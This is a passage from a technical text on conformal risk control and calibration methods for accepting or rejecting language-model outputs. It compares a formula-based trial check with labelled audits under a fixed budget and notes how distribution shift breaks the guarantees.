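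Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves average guarantees without the one-direction condition. These guarantees are looser when the algorithm is unstable, meaning that a small change in the calibration data can greatly change the result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) studies a finite grid of thresholds and bounds the risk by an amount that depends on the sample size.

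#### Stability-compensated calibration

Wang and colleagues developed stability-compensated calibration to repair LEC. The method uses one set of labelled examples to certify a cautious threshold, with an error rate well below the target. It uses a second set to loosen the threshold, but limits the number of additional answers accepted so that the average guarantee would hold even if all of them were wrong.

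In one run with Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, the target was 20% and the second set had 2,738 examples. The cautious threshold had a certified margin of 0.0806, a lower bound on its acceptance rate times the gap between the target and its error rate. Each additional wrong answer uses up 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 of the allowance, so the search could add at most 2,739 × 0.0806 / 0.8 answers, or 275 rounded down.

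The final guarantee is still an average over possible second sets. The high confidence applies only to the first step, which certifies the margin. Across 100 runs with this model and target, the method answered 77.5% of questions. With the same number of labels, a fixed grid with Clopper–Pearson bounds answered 99.9%, with an error rate of 16.0%.

#### New data

All these guarantees require new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Kotte transferred thresholds between datasets in 16 cases where the new dataset's error rate was above the target before any filtering, and in 14 of them the error rate among accepted answers still exceeded the target. The original calibration can't detect such a change, but a labelled audit of the new outputs would.

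### Audit and formula on one budget

Suppose a developer has a budget of 2,500 units, and generating a proposal uses one unit while a trial uses a fifth of a unit. If 30% of proposals have q = 0.9 and the rest have q = 0.6, the 57-trial check accepts about 60 in 200, as in the running example. The table compares this check with the shorter 24-out-of-29 check, using expected counts and separate 95% bounds. The formula uses exact binomial probabilities and Clopper–Pearson bounds.

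| | 57 trials per proposal | 29 trials per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals checked | 200 | 360 |
| Proposals accepted | 60 | 103 |
| Formula: share of accepted with q at most 0.6 | at most 0.3% | at most 3.2% |
| Fresh trials: mean q of accepted | at least 0.81 | at least 0.83 |
| Labels, if all are correct: error rate | at most 4.9% | at most 2.9% |

The budget covers the fresh trials (12 units for the longer check and 21 for the shorter one) but not the labels. If an expert label uses 40 units, the 59 error-free labels needed for a 5% bound use 2,360 units, almost as much as everything else.

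The longer check improves the formula's limit about tenfold, but the audits slightly favour the shorter check because they depend mainly on how many accepted outputs the developer has. A developer who plans to rely on labels can therefore use fewer trials and produce more outputs for the same money, provided the shorter check still rejects enough bad proposals.

The acceptance rate is still useful for budgeting when the quality guarantee comes from labels. The developer can bound both the acceptance rate and the error rate by giving each bound half the allowed failure probability. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) develops a joint certificate for the two rates when the developer uses the data to choose a setting from a grid.

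#### When the formula is still useful

Without labels, δ/L is usually the only practical bound on the share of accepted proposals with a low q. Fresh trials can bound this share only when the mean is very close to 1.

Labels also add little when the check itself defines success. For example, if a strategy only has to help a model write programs that pass a given set of unit tests, q measures exactly what the developer wants.

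A developer can also use the formula before any outputs exist, by assuming an acceptance rate and estimating K and the cost of the project from it. An audit can show later that a check is too weak, but not how many trials a stronger one would need.

The formula also has an advantage when the limit is very strict. Showing that at most 0.1% of accepted outputs are wrong requires 2,995 labels with no errors, about 50 times as many as a 5% limit requires. With L = 0.247 and a margin of 0.2, Hoeffding's formula needs 55 trials per proposal to limit bad proposals to 5% and 104 to limit them to 0.1%. The extra trials limit only the share of proposals with a low q.
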